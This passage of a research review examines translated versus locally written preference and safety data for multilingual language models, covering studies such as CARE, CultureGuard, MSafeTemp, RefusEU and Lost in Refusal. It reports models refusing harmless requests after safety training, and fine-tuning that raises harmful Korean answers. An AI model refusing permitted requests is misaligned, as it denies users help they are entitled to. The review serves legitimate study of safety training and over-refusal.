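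The procedure also assumes that the policy was right about each request. The paper gives three Indonesian examples of disputed pairs. In the first, the original label favours chess advice over a refusal for someone who wants to "destroy" an opponent. In the other two, it favours a refusal, once over a warning that taking many sleeping pills can be fatal and once over instructions for a herbal tea against anxiety. The paper attributes the disagreement with these labels to a native speaker in the text but to a reward model in the caption. An English speaker could object to the last two labels as easily as an Indonesian speaker, so nothing about them suggests that translation reversed a preference.

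The 13% to 20% disagreement in the first column does not measure translation loss, because the researchers did not have new English speakers judge the English pairs. Those speakers might have disagreed with the labels nearly as often.

Results from the reward models fit the prediction somewhat better. The ten best models were on average about six points less accurate in the other languages than in English on chat and safety pairs, but only about two points less accurate on reasoning pairs. Accuracy rose by one to three points when the researchers replaced a weaker translation system with Google's, so translation quality explains part of the gap. The rest may reflect the models' weaker command of those languages. In Indonesian, the models' choices changed mostly on chat pairs, whereas the human disputes were mostly about safety.

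### A project that assumes labels transfer

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MuRating*, select web pages for the first, long stage of training. They had four automated raters compare 300,000 pairs of English texts for quality, mainly educational value. They then translated pairs into 17 languages and explicitly assumed that the label, the probability that one text is better, stayed approximately the same. They justify this by the cancellation described above, in which a slight change of phrasing may shift the score of a single text but rarely changes which of two texts is better.

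They also discarded comparisons in which a rater's two scores were nearly equal, and they trained on a pair only if one text had at least a 75% chance of being better. In the Bradley–Terry formula, 75% corresponds to a margin of 1.1, so the uneven loss of 0.7 in the wedding note example would not have reversed any of these labels.

To test the idea, the researchers translated 200 pairs into Arabic and 200 into Spanish, then had GPT-4o score each text alone and choose between the two texts in each pair. The scores shifted between languages, especially for texts of middling quality, while the choices stayed much steadier. This supports the argument that losses shared by both texts cancel out. But the researchers had told GPT-4o to ignore which language a text was in, so the result doesn't show that Arabic or Spanish readers would have made the same choices.

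Small models trained on pages selected using the transferred labels averaged 51.0 points on 11 multilingual tests, compared with 49.2 when GPT-4o had judged the texts directly in their own languages. Part of the difference may come from combining four raters, since the direct method used only one.

No native speakers checked the labels. Professional translators rated samples of the translations, mostly above 4 out of 5, but did not assess the choice between texts. The researchers also trained a second rater on translations from a weaker model, and its scores correlated at about 0.98 with the first rater's. But both raters were trained on the same English labels, so their scores would agree even where those labels were wrong for readers of the translations.

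MuRating is a favourable case for label transfer because whether a text explains something clearly depends mostly on its content. Chen, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their rater works less well on stories and creative writing, where wording matters more.

### Native judgments compared with translated pairs

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected new judgments from native speakers on answers to 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Most of the answers came from nine language models. The speakers rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how well it fitted local expectations. The researchers then paired the highest-rated answer to each question with the lowest-rated, so the two ratings should be far apart in most pairs.

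They took many of the questions from Aya but found that much of what native speakers had written there was not about their own culture. After removing general questions, such as how many hearts an octopus has, they kept 1,324 of 4,909 Chinese items and only 457 of 14,210 Arabic ones.

Guo and colleagues used DPO to train four models on CARE and, separately, on translated versions of UltraFeedback and OpenOrca, two English datasets of machine-generated preferences. They also trained on *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which contains untranslated human judgments on general subjects. GPT-4o then scored each model's answers to 150 questions per culture by comparing them with human-approved answers. The table gives the average scores for Chinese, out of 10.

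| Model | No further training | UltraFeedback, translated | OpenOrca, translated | HelpSteer3, human, general | CARE, human, cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.26 | 6.13 | 6.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.29 | 7.55 | 7.43 | 7.00 | 7.61 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 | 4.16 | 3.26 | 3.28 | 4.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 | 3.31 | 3.48 | 3.69 | 3.61 |

Across the three languages, CARE did better than a translated dataset in 19 of 20 comparisons. The exception, Llama in Arabic, is practically a tie at 3.87 against 3.88 for UltraFeedback. Qwen's lead in Chinese is also too small to mean much with 150 questions. The translated sets were about three times larger in Arabic, about 17 times larger in Japanese, and only slightly larger in Chinese.

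The HelpSteer3 results cast doubt on the idea that native judgments are better than transferred ones. People made its judgments, and the data was not translated from English, yet in Chinese it did worse than translated UltraFeedback for three of the four models, and with Gemma it did worst of all. It had about 1,100 Chinese pairs, fewer than the other datasets, which may explain some of this. In Japanese, about 200 HelpSteer3 pairs did better than 12,900 translated OpenOrca pairs for three of the four models, but those differences were mostly small.

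CARE's advantage may therefore come more from the subject of its questions than from the nationality of its annotators. Both CARE and the test, whose questions were held back from the same collection, are about local culture. In a further experiment that supports this explanation, the researchers trained Llama separately on equal numbers of CARE pairs about the annotators' own culture and about foreign cultures. The pairs about foreign cultures helped less with questions on local culture, even though they came from the same native-speaker project. A mixture of both helped most.

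Training on CARE also improved most models' results on two other cultural tests, but not on the Arabic part of one of them, INCLUDE.

Preference pairs can only partly make up for a model's lack of cultural knowledge. Llama scored 2.63 on the Japanese questions, and training on CARE raised this to 3.11. A version first trained on much more Japanese text scored 5.69, and CARE raised that to 6.01. This fits the view that models get most of their knowledge before fine-tuning.

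CARE changes the questions, the answers and the source of the labels all at once, so it can't show how many translated labels are wrong. Researchers could find out by training two copies of a model on the same translated pairs, one with the original labels and one with labels from native speakers. They would also need a test of both manner and knowledge. *IndoPref* (2025), an Indonesian dataset, could supply one, because native speakers wrote many of its requests and rated the answers for relevance and fluency. For reward models, *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) offers a test covering ten cultures, which Gureja and colleagues had left for later work.

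### Translating only one of the two answers

Translation losses cannot cancel out if only one answer in a pair is a translation. An earlier method, language imbalance driven rewarding, builds such pairs. A model translates its own English answer into, say, Spanish, and the method ranks the translation above the answer the model wrote directly in Spanish, on the assumption that the model reasons better in English. For English requests, the method ranks the direct answer above one translated into English.

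*CM-Align* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on three models. The table shows how often each model's answers to general requests beat GPT-3.5's, adjusted for length.

| Model | English, before and after | Average of six other languages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.1%, 72.9% | 28.6%, 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 43.2%, 62.7% | 23.4%, 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1%, 70.8% | 40.9%, 38.0% |

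All three models improved in English, where training favoured direct answers, and got worse on average in the other languages, where it favoured translations, as one would expect if they had learned translation errors and translationese from the pairs. There were exceptions, such as Qwen's rate in Chinese, which more than doubled. The results also depend on how well a model translates its own answers, and models this small probably don't translate very well.

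Zhang, Liang and colleagues avoid translated answers in their own method. The model writes 30 answers in English and 30 in each other language. The researchers pick the English answer that agrees best with the rest and use it as a reference. In Spanish, for example, they then treat the answer closest in meaning to that reference as the better one and the furthest as the worse one. The average for the six other languages rose to about 39% for the two smaller models and 54% for the largest.

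Dataset builders can also use translation errors deliberately. *CAPO* (2025) pairs raw machine translations with human-corrected versions and labels the corrected versions as better. These labels apply to the target-language text, so they don't have to remain valid after translation. A model can learn to translate better from such pairs, but not which of two independent answers readers would prefer.

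### Scoring answers in the language they were written in

Two other methods leave the answers untranslated and carry over only the preferences. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, started with a Llama 3 model that had already learned English preferences through DPO. Their method has four steps:

1. They machine-translate 3,000 English requests into Spanish, Russian, German and French.
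2. The model writes ten answers to each request in that language.
3. They score each answer against the English request, with an added instruction to answer in, for example, German. The score is how much more probable the answer is for the model than for its version before preference training, minus a penalty for length.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair for further DPO training.

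The researchers compared scoring methods by how often each agreed with GPT-4o about which of two answers was better. In languages other than English, their method agreed 61% to 69% of the time. Agreement was 54% to 57% when the answers were scored against a translated request, and 46% to 48%, no better than chance, when the answers were translated into English before scoring. This is a clear case of translation removing the differences that a score depends on, although the figures are rough, with 100 pairs per language, and the translator was a language model whose mistakes may not be typical.

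After two rounds of training, the model's average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 13.7% to 26.4%, but its answers also became about a third longer. Adjusted for length, the win rate rose from 12.3% to 18.2%. The adjusted rate in English also rose, from 17.2% to 21.2%, so the gain outside English isn't purely a transfer of preferences. In a separate run, the unadjusted rate roughly doubled in Thai and tripled in Bengali, but in Swahili it rose only from 3.4% to 6.3%.

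Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, used a separate reward model, built on a multilingual language model but trained only on English preferences. They machine-translated 20,000 requests into six European languages, and the model they were training wrote 64 answers to each. They used the highest-scoring answer as the better one in each pair. The worse one was an answer scoring about two standard deviations below the average, because earlier work in English had found that this works better than using the lowest-scoring answer.

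They justify using an English reward model with the same argument, that only the difference between scores matters. The model might score every Danish answer lower than its English equivalent, but the preference pairs will be right as long as it ranks the Danish answers correctly against each other.

After training on all seven languages, including English, the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM matched or beat its original score on fixed-answer tests in six of them, with gains of about one point or less. A 3-billion-parameter Aya model did the same in four of the seven. On open-ended requests, the trained models beat their original versions in 28 of 30 comparisons by two LLM judges. With the stronger judge, EuroLLM won a modest 54% to 58% of the time in the seven main languages.

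Zhang, Basirat and Elliott contrast this with ordinary fine-tuning on translated requests and answers in all the languages, which lowered EuroLLM's scores by four to ten points. They see this as evidence that preference training is robust to translation noise because the noise affects both answers. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because only the requests in their preference data were translated, so the answers had no translation noise to cancel. They also fine-tuned with a learning rate 40 times higher than the one for preference training, and the earlier experiments with Aya data showed that a lower rate alone can eliminate the harm from translated data. But translation probably caused some of the drop. When the researchers fine-tuned EuroLLM on one language at a time, its score fell by only 0.1 points in English, where the data was original, but by 7.6 points in Italian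 and 5.3 in Danish, where it was translated.

In another of their experiments, EuroLLM's gains were mostly smaller when it was trained on answers written by the Aya model than when it learned from its own. The answers in a translated preference dataset always come from a writer other than the model being trained, so they may have this disadvantage however good the translation is.

It is hard to tell which of the two methods is better. In CroCo's tests, a model trained with implicit cross-lingual rewarding scored well below EuroLLM, but it was built on a different base model, with 8 billion parameters.

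Both methods reduce the damage that translators do, but neither adjusts for differences in taste. If the English preferences favour secular consolation for a grieving person, the German and Bengali pairs will too. Yang and colleagues leave cultural preferences for future work. CroCo's researchers tested only European languages written in the Latin alphabet and used no human judges. Relying on LLM judges is a particular problem for pairs decided by tone. Kunz and colleagues found that models often fail to favour an idiomatic Swedish sentence over a stilted one, so an LLM judge could miss the losses most likely to reverse a label.

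## Safety data: translated, adapted and locally written

Even if a translator renders every harmful request, refusal and "unsafe" label correctly, the translated dataset can miss harms people face in the new country that the English dataset never included. Translation theory led to the prediction that translated safety data would cover global harms better than local ones. To test this, researchers have to measure both harmful answers and over-refusal, since a model that refuses everything gives no harmful answers but is useless.

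### Harmful requests from native speakers

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) built the first multilingual set of harmful requests that separates global from local harm. They paid native speakers of eight languages to write about 900 requests each and label every one. One global request, in Spanish, asks about a method of suicide. A local one, in Filipino, asks why the Badjao should not be educated, and the harm is clear only to readers who know that the Badjao are an indigenous people whom Philippine schools have left out.

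The writers labelled 34% of the 7,419 requests as local, with the share ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. Differences that large probably reflect how each group understood the instructions as well as what happens in their countries.

Some local harms don't involve insults. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a model whose answers to Hausa speakers described toxic local products as safe for people. Someone translating English safety data would be unlikely to come across those products.

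The researchers then tested whether training on global harms helps with local ones, and vice versa. They took 50 global and 50 local requests per language and had a language model write variations. Two models answered each request, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. The team mixed these pairs with general preference data, so that safety pairs made up 15% of the total, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Aya model in six languages, first by fine-tuning and then with DPO. GPT-4 also judged the results.

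| Safety requests used in training | Harmful answers to local requests | Harmful answers to global requests |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | about 26% | about 36% |
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on global requests improved the model's handling of local harms considerably, more than the prediction suggests. Training on local requests worked better still, but its advantage was no greater on local harms than on global ones. If the local requests had taught the model something specific about local culture, the advantage should have been greater on local harms. They may just be better training examples, perhaps because the harm in them is less obvious. With fine-tuning alone, training on local requests and training on global ones gave results less than two points apart on both tests.

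Native speakers wrote the global requests too, so the experiment compares subject matter rather than ways of producing data, and it provides no direct evidence about translated data.

GPT-4 also missed much of the harm. In a sample of answers, native speakers judged 56.7% of the starting model's answers harmful, while GPT-4 judged 30.8% harmful. After training on both kinds of request, the figures were 30.5% and 14.4%. Harmful answers fell by roughly half by both measures, so the training worked, but differences of three or four points between datasets are less certain. In French, harmful answers to local requests increased after training. The researchers tested the general quality of the models' answers but not over-refusal.

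### Adapting a guard model's data

Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, adapted an English safety dataset to eight other languages to train a guard model. The team, at NVIDIA, automated the whole process:

1. **Sort.** A language model separates items tied to a particular culture from general ones. A request for another joke about Jews counts as cultural, and a question about how to rob a house counts as general.
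2. **Adapt.** A second model rewrites the cultural items in English for each target culture, changing names, places, festivals and so on but keeping the intent. For India, the request becomes one for a joke about Sardars, a term for Sikhs.
3. **Relabel.** Four models vote on whether the adapted item is safe. The team keeps it only if the majority agrees with the original label.
4. **Translate.** Google Translate puts adapted and general items into the target language.
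5. **Filter.** The team translates each item back into English and has an English guard model label both English versions. If the labels differ, they drop the item. Another model removes poor translations.

The first two steps resemble the sorting that Korean researchers did by hand for KoBBQ, but here people looked only at a small sample of the adaptations. Lemofouet and colleagues describe the data as validated by native speakers, while Joshi and colleagues say the method needs no human input. GPT-4o rated the adaptations 3.74 out of 5 on average, and some items were unchanged or changed only superficially.

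The third and fifth steps protect the labels but may discard some of the most useful items. For example, an insult may be mild in English while its Indian counterpart has set off riots. The four models might rightly change the label from safe to unsafe, but the team would then discard the item. Back-translation has a similar effect on slurs. If Google translates a Hindi slur as a neutral English word, the English guard classifies it as safe, and the team discards that item too. The remaining items are mostly ones on which English-centred models already agree.

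### How much the adaptation added

The team compared three guard models built on the same base, using F1, a score that falls with both misses and false alarms. Averaged over eight tests, the guard trained only on English scored 64.2, the one trained on translated data scored 81.7, and the one trained on adapted and translated data scored 82.8. Translation raised the score by 17.5 points, and adaptation added another 1.1.

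The last step may be small because most of the tests are themselves translations, which would hide the benefits of local data. The scores for each test allow a partial check.

| Test | Where its items come from | Translated training data | With adaptation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard requests | The team's own pipeline | 84.8 | 85.6 | +0.7 |
| CultureGuard answers | The team's own pipeline | 85.5 | 85.6 | +0.1 |
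| PolyGuardPrompts requests | Real conversations and translations | 74.9 | 78.9 | +4.0 |
| PolyGuardPrompts answers | Real conversations and translations | 71.4 | 70.8 | −0.6 |
| RTP-LX | Manual translations, annotated for local toxicity | 90.4 | 89.9 | −0.5 |
| MultiJail | Translations | 92.9 | 93.7 | +0.8 |
| XSafety | Translations | 59.9 | 62.9 | +3.0 |
| Aya red-teaming | Native speakers | 93.8 | 94.9 | +1.1 |

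The last row shows an average gain on the requests that native speakers wrote for Aakanksha and colleagues. If translated tests were hiding the benefit, the gain there should be much larger. But the guard trained on translations already scored close to the maximum on these requests, and about two thirds of them concern global harms. The writers labelled every request as global or local, but the table gives only one score for the whole set. Separate scores would directly test the prediction about local harms. The set also contains only harmful requests, so a guard could score higher by flagging more of everything.

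About four fifths of the total gain comes from two tests, XSafety and the PolyGuardPrompts requests, which both rely at least partly on translations. It is hard to see why substitutions such as replacing Jews with Sardars would help a guard on these tests. Adaptation may instead have helped because it made the training text more varied or because the vote in the third step removed doubtful items. A quality filter added later raised the average by another 1.1 points, as much as adaptation had.

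This experiment shows that translated data makes a far better multilingual guard than English data alone, but not that automatic adaptation teaches a guard about local harms. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list of harm categories may leave out some that are specific to a culture.

A result from Singapore suggests that translation works less well where people mix languages. Lemofouet and colleagues report that the builders of LionGuard 2, a content filter for Singapore, found that naively translated training data lowered its performance. The filter uses local harm categories and text in Singlish, a mixture of English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Translation into standard Malay or Chinese would not have produced such text. The filter outperformed commercial ones.

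### When the translator refuses

Many language models refuse to translate harmful text because they have learned not to produce such content and don't reliably distinguish translating a request from fulfilling it. Dataset builders may therefore have to choose a tool because it accepts harmful text rather than because it translates best.

Joshi and colleagues chose Mixtral-8x22B, an open model from 2024, for the adaptation partly because it would not refuse harmful items. That choice may partly explain the modest ratings for its adaptations. They preferred Google Translate for the same reason, and because it had done best in their internal comparison.

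Refusals can also leave a dataset translated by two different systems. Paul and colleagues used a language model to translate the ordinary items in their Hindi data and Google to translate the unsafe ones, about 5% of the total. In their own quality check, about 50% of the language model's translations of instruction data received less than full marks, compared with 55% of Google's. For preference data, the figures were 50% and 60%.

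That quality gap is modest, but the division could cause another problem. If one system translated nearly all the harmful requests in a dataset and another translated the harmless ones, a model might learn to refuse anything that sounds like the first system. A classifier can identify translated text from common words alone, so the text would contain cues that a model could learn. Users who write in a similarly stiff style would then get more refusals. Nobody seems to have tested this. Builders could avoid the risk by translating a matching set of harmless requests with the same system.

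A translator that complies may still soften the text. If an insult comes out mild but keeps its "unsafe" label, a guard trained on it will learn to flag mild language. Lemofouet and colleagues describe work on translating Singlish that aims to preserve toxicity.

### Templates with local names

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, get around refusals by removing the harmful words before translating. A language model replaces those words in an English request with labelled slots, such as "illicit substance", and then translates the rest of the sentence, which is harmless by itself. Next, it fills the slots directly in the target language in one of three ways:

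- with generic harmful terms that could appear anywhere;
- with names from a "cultural card", a list of local groups, organizations, events and sensitive subjects;
- with harmless terms, to create a request that looks similar but deserves an answer.

In one example, the English request is for a role play in which a recruiter turns down women over 35. The recruiter turns down older people in the generic Swiss German version and asylum seekers in the localized one, which calls them *Asylante*, an often disparaging word.

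The resulting dataset, MSafeTemp, contains more than a million requests. The training requests come from 2,500 English originals and cover 44 languages, and a separate test set expands 200 other originals into 60 languages. A language model wrote the cultural cards, and the researchers reviewed them by hand only for a few languages they knew.

Local names fitted only about 28% of the templates. Many harms, such as burglary, have no local version because they don't depend on a particular ethnic group or historical event. The method also starts from English requests, so it can insert a Hausa product into an English question but can't produce questions that no English speaker thought to ask.

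In a paired comparison of seven models, five gave fewer unsafe answers to localized requests than to generic ones on one test, and six did so on the other. On the 60-language test, for example, the largest Apertus model's rate of unsafe answers was 13.0% for generic requests and 6.0% for localized ones. The smaller Apertus model's rate was higher for localized requests, at 12.2% compared with 10.1%. Most models may detect harm more easily when a request names a real extremist group.

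The two kinds of request exposed different failures. When the researchers changed only the names, both kinds succeeded about equally often. But only 40% to 45% of the harmful behaviours that either kind drew out appeared with both, and almost half of the rest appeared only with local names.

Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that localized data reveals failures that translation misses. It did in these tests, but any change of filling might do the same. They also found that testing a template with a single filling misses about half of the templates that can draw an unsafe answer. Two sets of generic fillings would therefore also often draw unsafe answers from different templates, and the 40% to 45% should be compared with the overlap between their results.

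Safety experts provided 15 sets of ratings across 11 languages, in which they were native or fluent speakers. They found the requests natural and culturally fitting, and agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. The 65% is a rough figure because each language had only one or two raters. Some experts said that a request labelled harmless could do damage in certain situations. The researchers use the harmless requests to measure over-refusal. GPT-OSS-20B refused 32% of them on one test and 45% on the other, but some of those refusals may have been right.

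### What training on the templates did

Neuwinger and colleagues also trained several models on MSafeTemp, first with fine-tuning on refusals and helpful answers, then with DPO. The table shows results on the 60-language test for three models that were already instruction-tuned.

| Model | Unsafe answers: before, after fine-tuning, after DPO | Harmless requests refused: before, after fine-tuning, after DPO |
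|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3%, 3.0%, 1.4% | 10.3%, 13.4%, 6.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5%, 4.3%, 2.9% | 2.7%, 28.4%, 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9%, 1.7%, 2.0% | 4.5%, 14.1%, 5.3% |

Unsafe answers fell sharply in every case, including in languages not in the training data. Fine-tuning made all three models refuse more harmless requests, and DPO undid much of this, though Olmo still refused seven times as many as before. On a separate over-refusal test, Llama's refusals rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, so its apparent recovery in the table may not extend to other kinds of request. The researchers judged about a fifth of the items in that test to be harmful, but this alone can't explain such a large rise. Training also lowered Llama's mathematics score from 84.0% to 68.5%.

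These runs can't show whether localized requests are better for training than generic ones, because they mix the two. Localized requests make up only about 5% of the training corpus, so most of the improvement probably comes from translated templates with generic fillings. A useful next experiment would be to train one copy of a model on each kind, with the same templates and number of requests, and test both on harms that local people have written about.

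The labels also need checking, because each request inherits the label of its English original. The researchers note that a local name can make a request more serious than that label suggests. In the harmless set, if the experts are right about the other 35%, the training data sometimes presents a request as safe to answer when it isn't, though another model did check the answers.

### Refusal training in English and in twelve languages

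A developer could avoid much of this work if refusals learned in English carried over to other languages. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani tested this with RefusEU, a dataset in 12 European languages.

To build RefusEU, researchers translated descriptions of crimes, writing styles and instructions from Polish, then had language models write harmful requests directly in each language. They kept a request only if two guard models classified it as unsafe. Each request is paired with a refusal labelled as better and a harmful answer labelled as worse. In a manual check of 1,200 samples, every answer labelled as better was a valid refusal. No native speakers wrote requests, so the data covers the same 14 crime categories in every language and few if any local harms.

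The researchers used DPO to train two Llama models that lacked refusal behavior. The table shows the average share of harmful answers across all 12 languages and the six with fewer resources, such as Czech and Latvian.

| Training data | 8B, all languages | 8B, fewer resources | 70B, all languages | 70B, fewer resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 59.0% | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2.5% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 9.1% |
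| All 12 languages | 3.5% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| All except English | 2.1% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English training alone is not enough, and the larger model's results support this. After English training, that model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of Slovenian requests, compared with 1.5% after training in all 12 languages. But the multilingual set was 12 times larger, so the amount of data could explain part of the difference.

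The paper states that balanced training produced the lowest rates for both models, but its results show that the smaller 8B model did better with English training alone, especially in the smaller languages. When each run used a single language and the same number of examples, training in English worked better than training in the test language for seven of the other 11 languages, including Polish and Latvian.

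After English-only training, the 8B model also often stopped answering in the user's language, a failure that its good scores don't reflect. The share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A Czech user who gets an English refusal is safe from a harmful answer but may not understand why the model won't help. This is an extreme case of the prediction that a model can learn when to refuse without learning how to word the refusal appropriately. The rest of that prediction is untested, because none of these studies had native speakers compare translated refusals with locally written ones.

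The researchers did not measure over-refusal either. That test is particularly important here because the preferred response in every training pair is a refusal. The models' general knowledge scores barely changed, but multiple-choice exam questions are unlikely to trigger refusals.

### Translating only the requests

Translated refusals may be stilted, and producing new ones in every language is expensive. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires neither. It uses two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. If the request is for help with a burglary, in Javanese, the student is given only the Javanese text, while the teacher also gets an English version and instructions to reason in English before answering in Javanese. The teacher is more likely to refuse because it can use what the model learned from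 English safety training.

Training makes the student behave more like the teacher. In one version of the method, the student writes an answer and both copies assign probabilities to every possible next word at each point. The quantity to reduce is:

loss = average over the words of [weight × D(student, teacher)]

D measures how far the student's probabilities are from the fixed teacher's and is zero when they match. The weight is large where the teacher gives a word a high probability and the student gives it a low one. This concentrates training on words that decide whether an answer is a refusal, such as "can't".

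The researchers trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested in ten languages. For Llama 3 8B, the average failure rate on MultiJail fell from 21.2% to 2.0%. In Swahili, which was not in the training data, it fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. The model's score on a multilingual knowledge test stayed at 48.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers in the four languages reduced the average failure rate only to 8.5% and lowered the knowledge score to 17.7%.

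Qwen3 8B did less well in Swahili. Another version of the method reduced its failure rate from 94.9% to 63.8%, counting both unsafe and unusable answers as failures. After training, only 6.7% of its answers were unsafe, but 57.1% were unusable because the model could not write Swahili well enough, a problem that safety training does not fix.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a model with strong English safeguards and good translations of the requests. This means that someone still has to get a translator to handle harmful text. The method also copies the English model's judgment. It can spread a refusal to help with burglary, but it can spread an understanding of why a question about the Badjao is harmful only if the model already has that understanding in English. A teacher that refuses too much in English would pass on its over-refusal as well, and the main tests, which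 cover safety, knowledge and mathematics, do not measure this.

### Guard scores and native readers

Nearly all the results above depend on a language model or guard to label answers as harmful or not. *Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) compared one such guard's labels with human judgments.

Researchers fine-tuned a small Aya model on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese, as a company might do when building a support assistant. They then gave it 291 harmful requests. A guard model flagged 5.2% of its Korean answers before fine-tuning and 17.9% afterwards, with no clear change in English. The increase also appeared when they left out the Korean instructions, and when they trained on items people had written or edited for Aya, so bad Korean translations were not the main cause.

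Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers without knowing which model had written them. They found increases of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 percentage points. The guard's figure for the same training run was 14.1, so the damage was real but smaller than the guard's figure indicated. The guard also flagged 5.5 points more of the fine-tuned model's Korean answers to harmless requests, which suggests that its results depended partly on the style of the answers. Human readers disagreed too, since an author who read some of the same material detected no increase.

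Native speakers found more harm than the model judging the answers in the study by Aakanksha and colleagues, but less in this experiment, so developers have no simple correction to apply to automatic scores. Small differences between datasets are also doubtful because results vary with the random seed. Three runs of this experiment that differed only in their seed gave Korean rates of 15.5%, 18.9% and 19.2%. That spread is larger than the 1.1 points that adaptation added in CultureGuard, although the two experiments measure different things.

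The researchers repaired most of the damage by adding five copies each of 47 refusals to the harmless training data. The original model had written these refusals in the three languages. In the two runs they report, the Korean rate fell to 6.2%. But the model then refused about 15% of harmless English requests that looked dangerous, compared with 6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 9.6% before any fine-tuning. In Korean, such refusals rose from 5.6% to between 10% and 11%.

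Nikkumbh and colleagues advise developers to repeat safety tests in every language a model will serve, and to run the same guard on answers to harmless requests. They should also have a native speaker read a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. The sample can be fairly small. The outside readers judged pairs of Korean answers to between 150 and 225 requests, which was enough to confirm the increase and show that the guard had overstated it.
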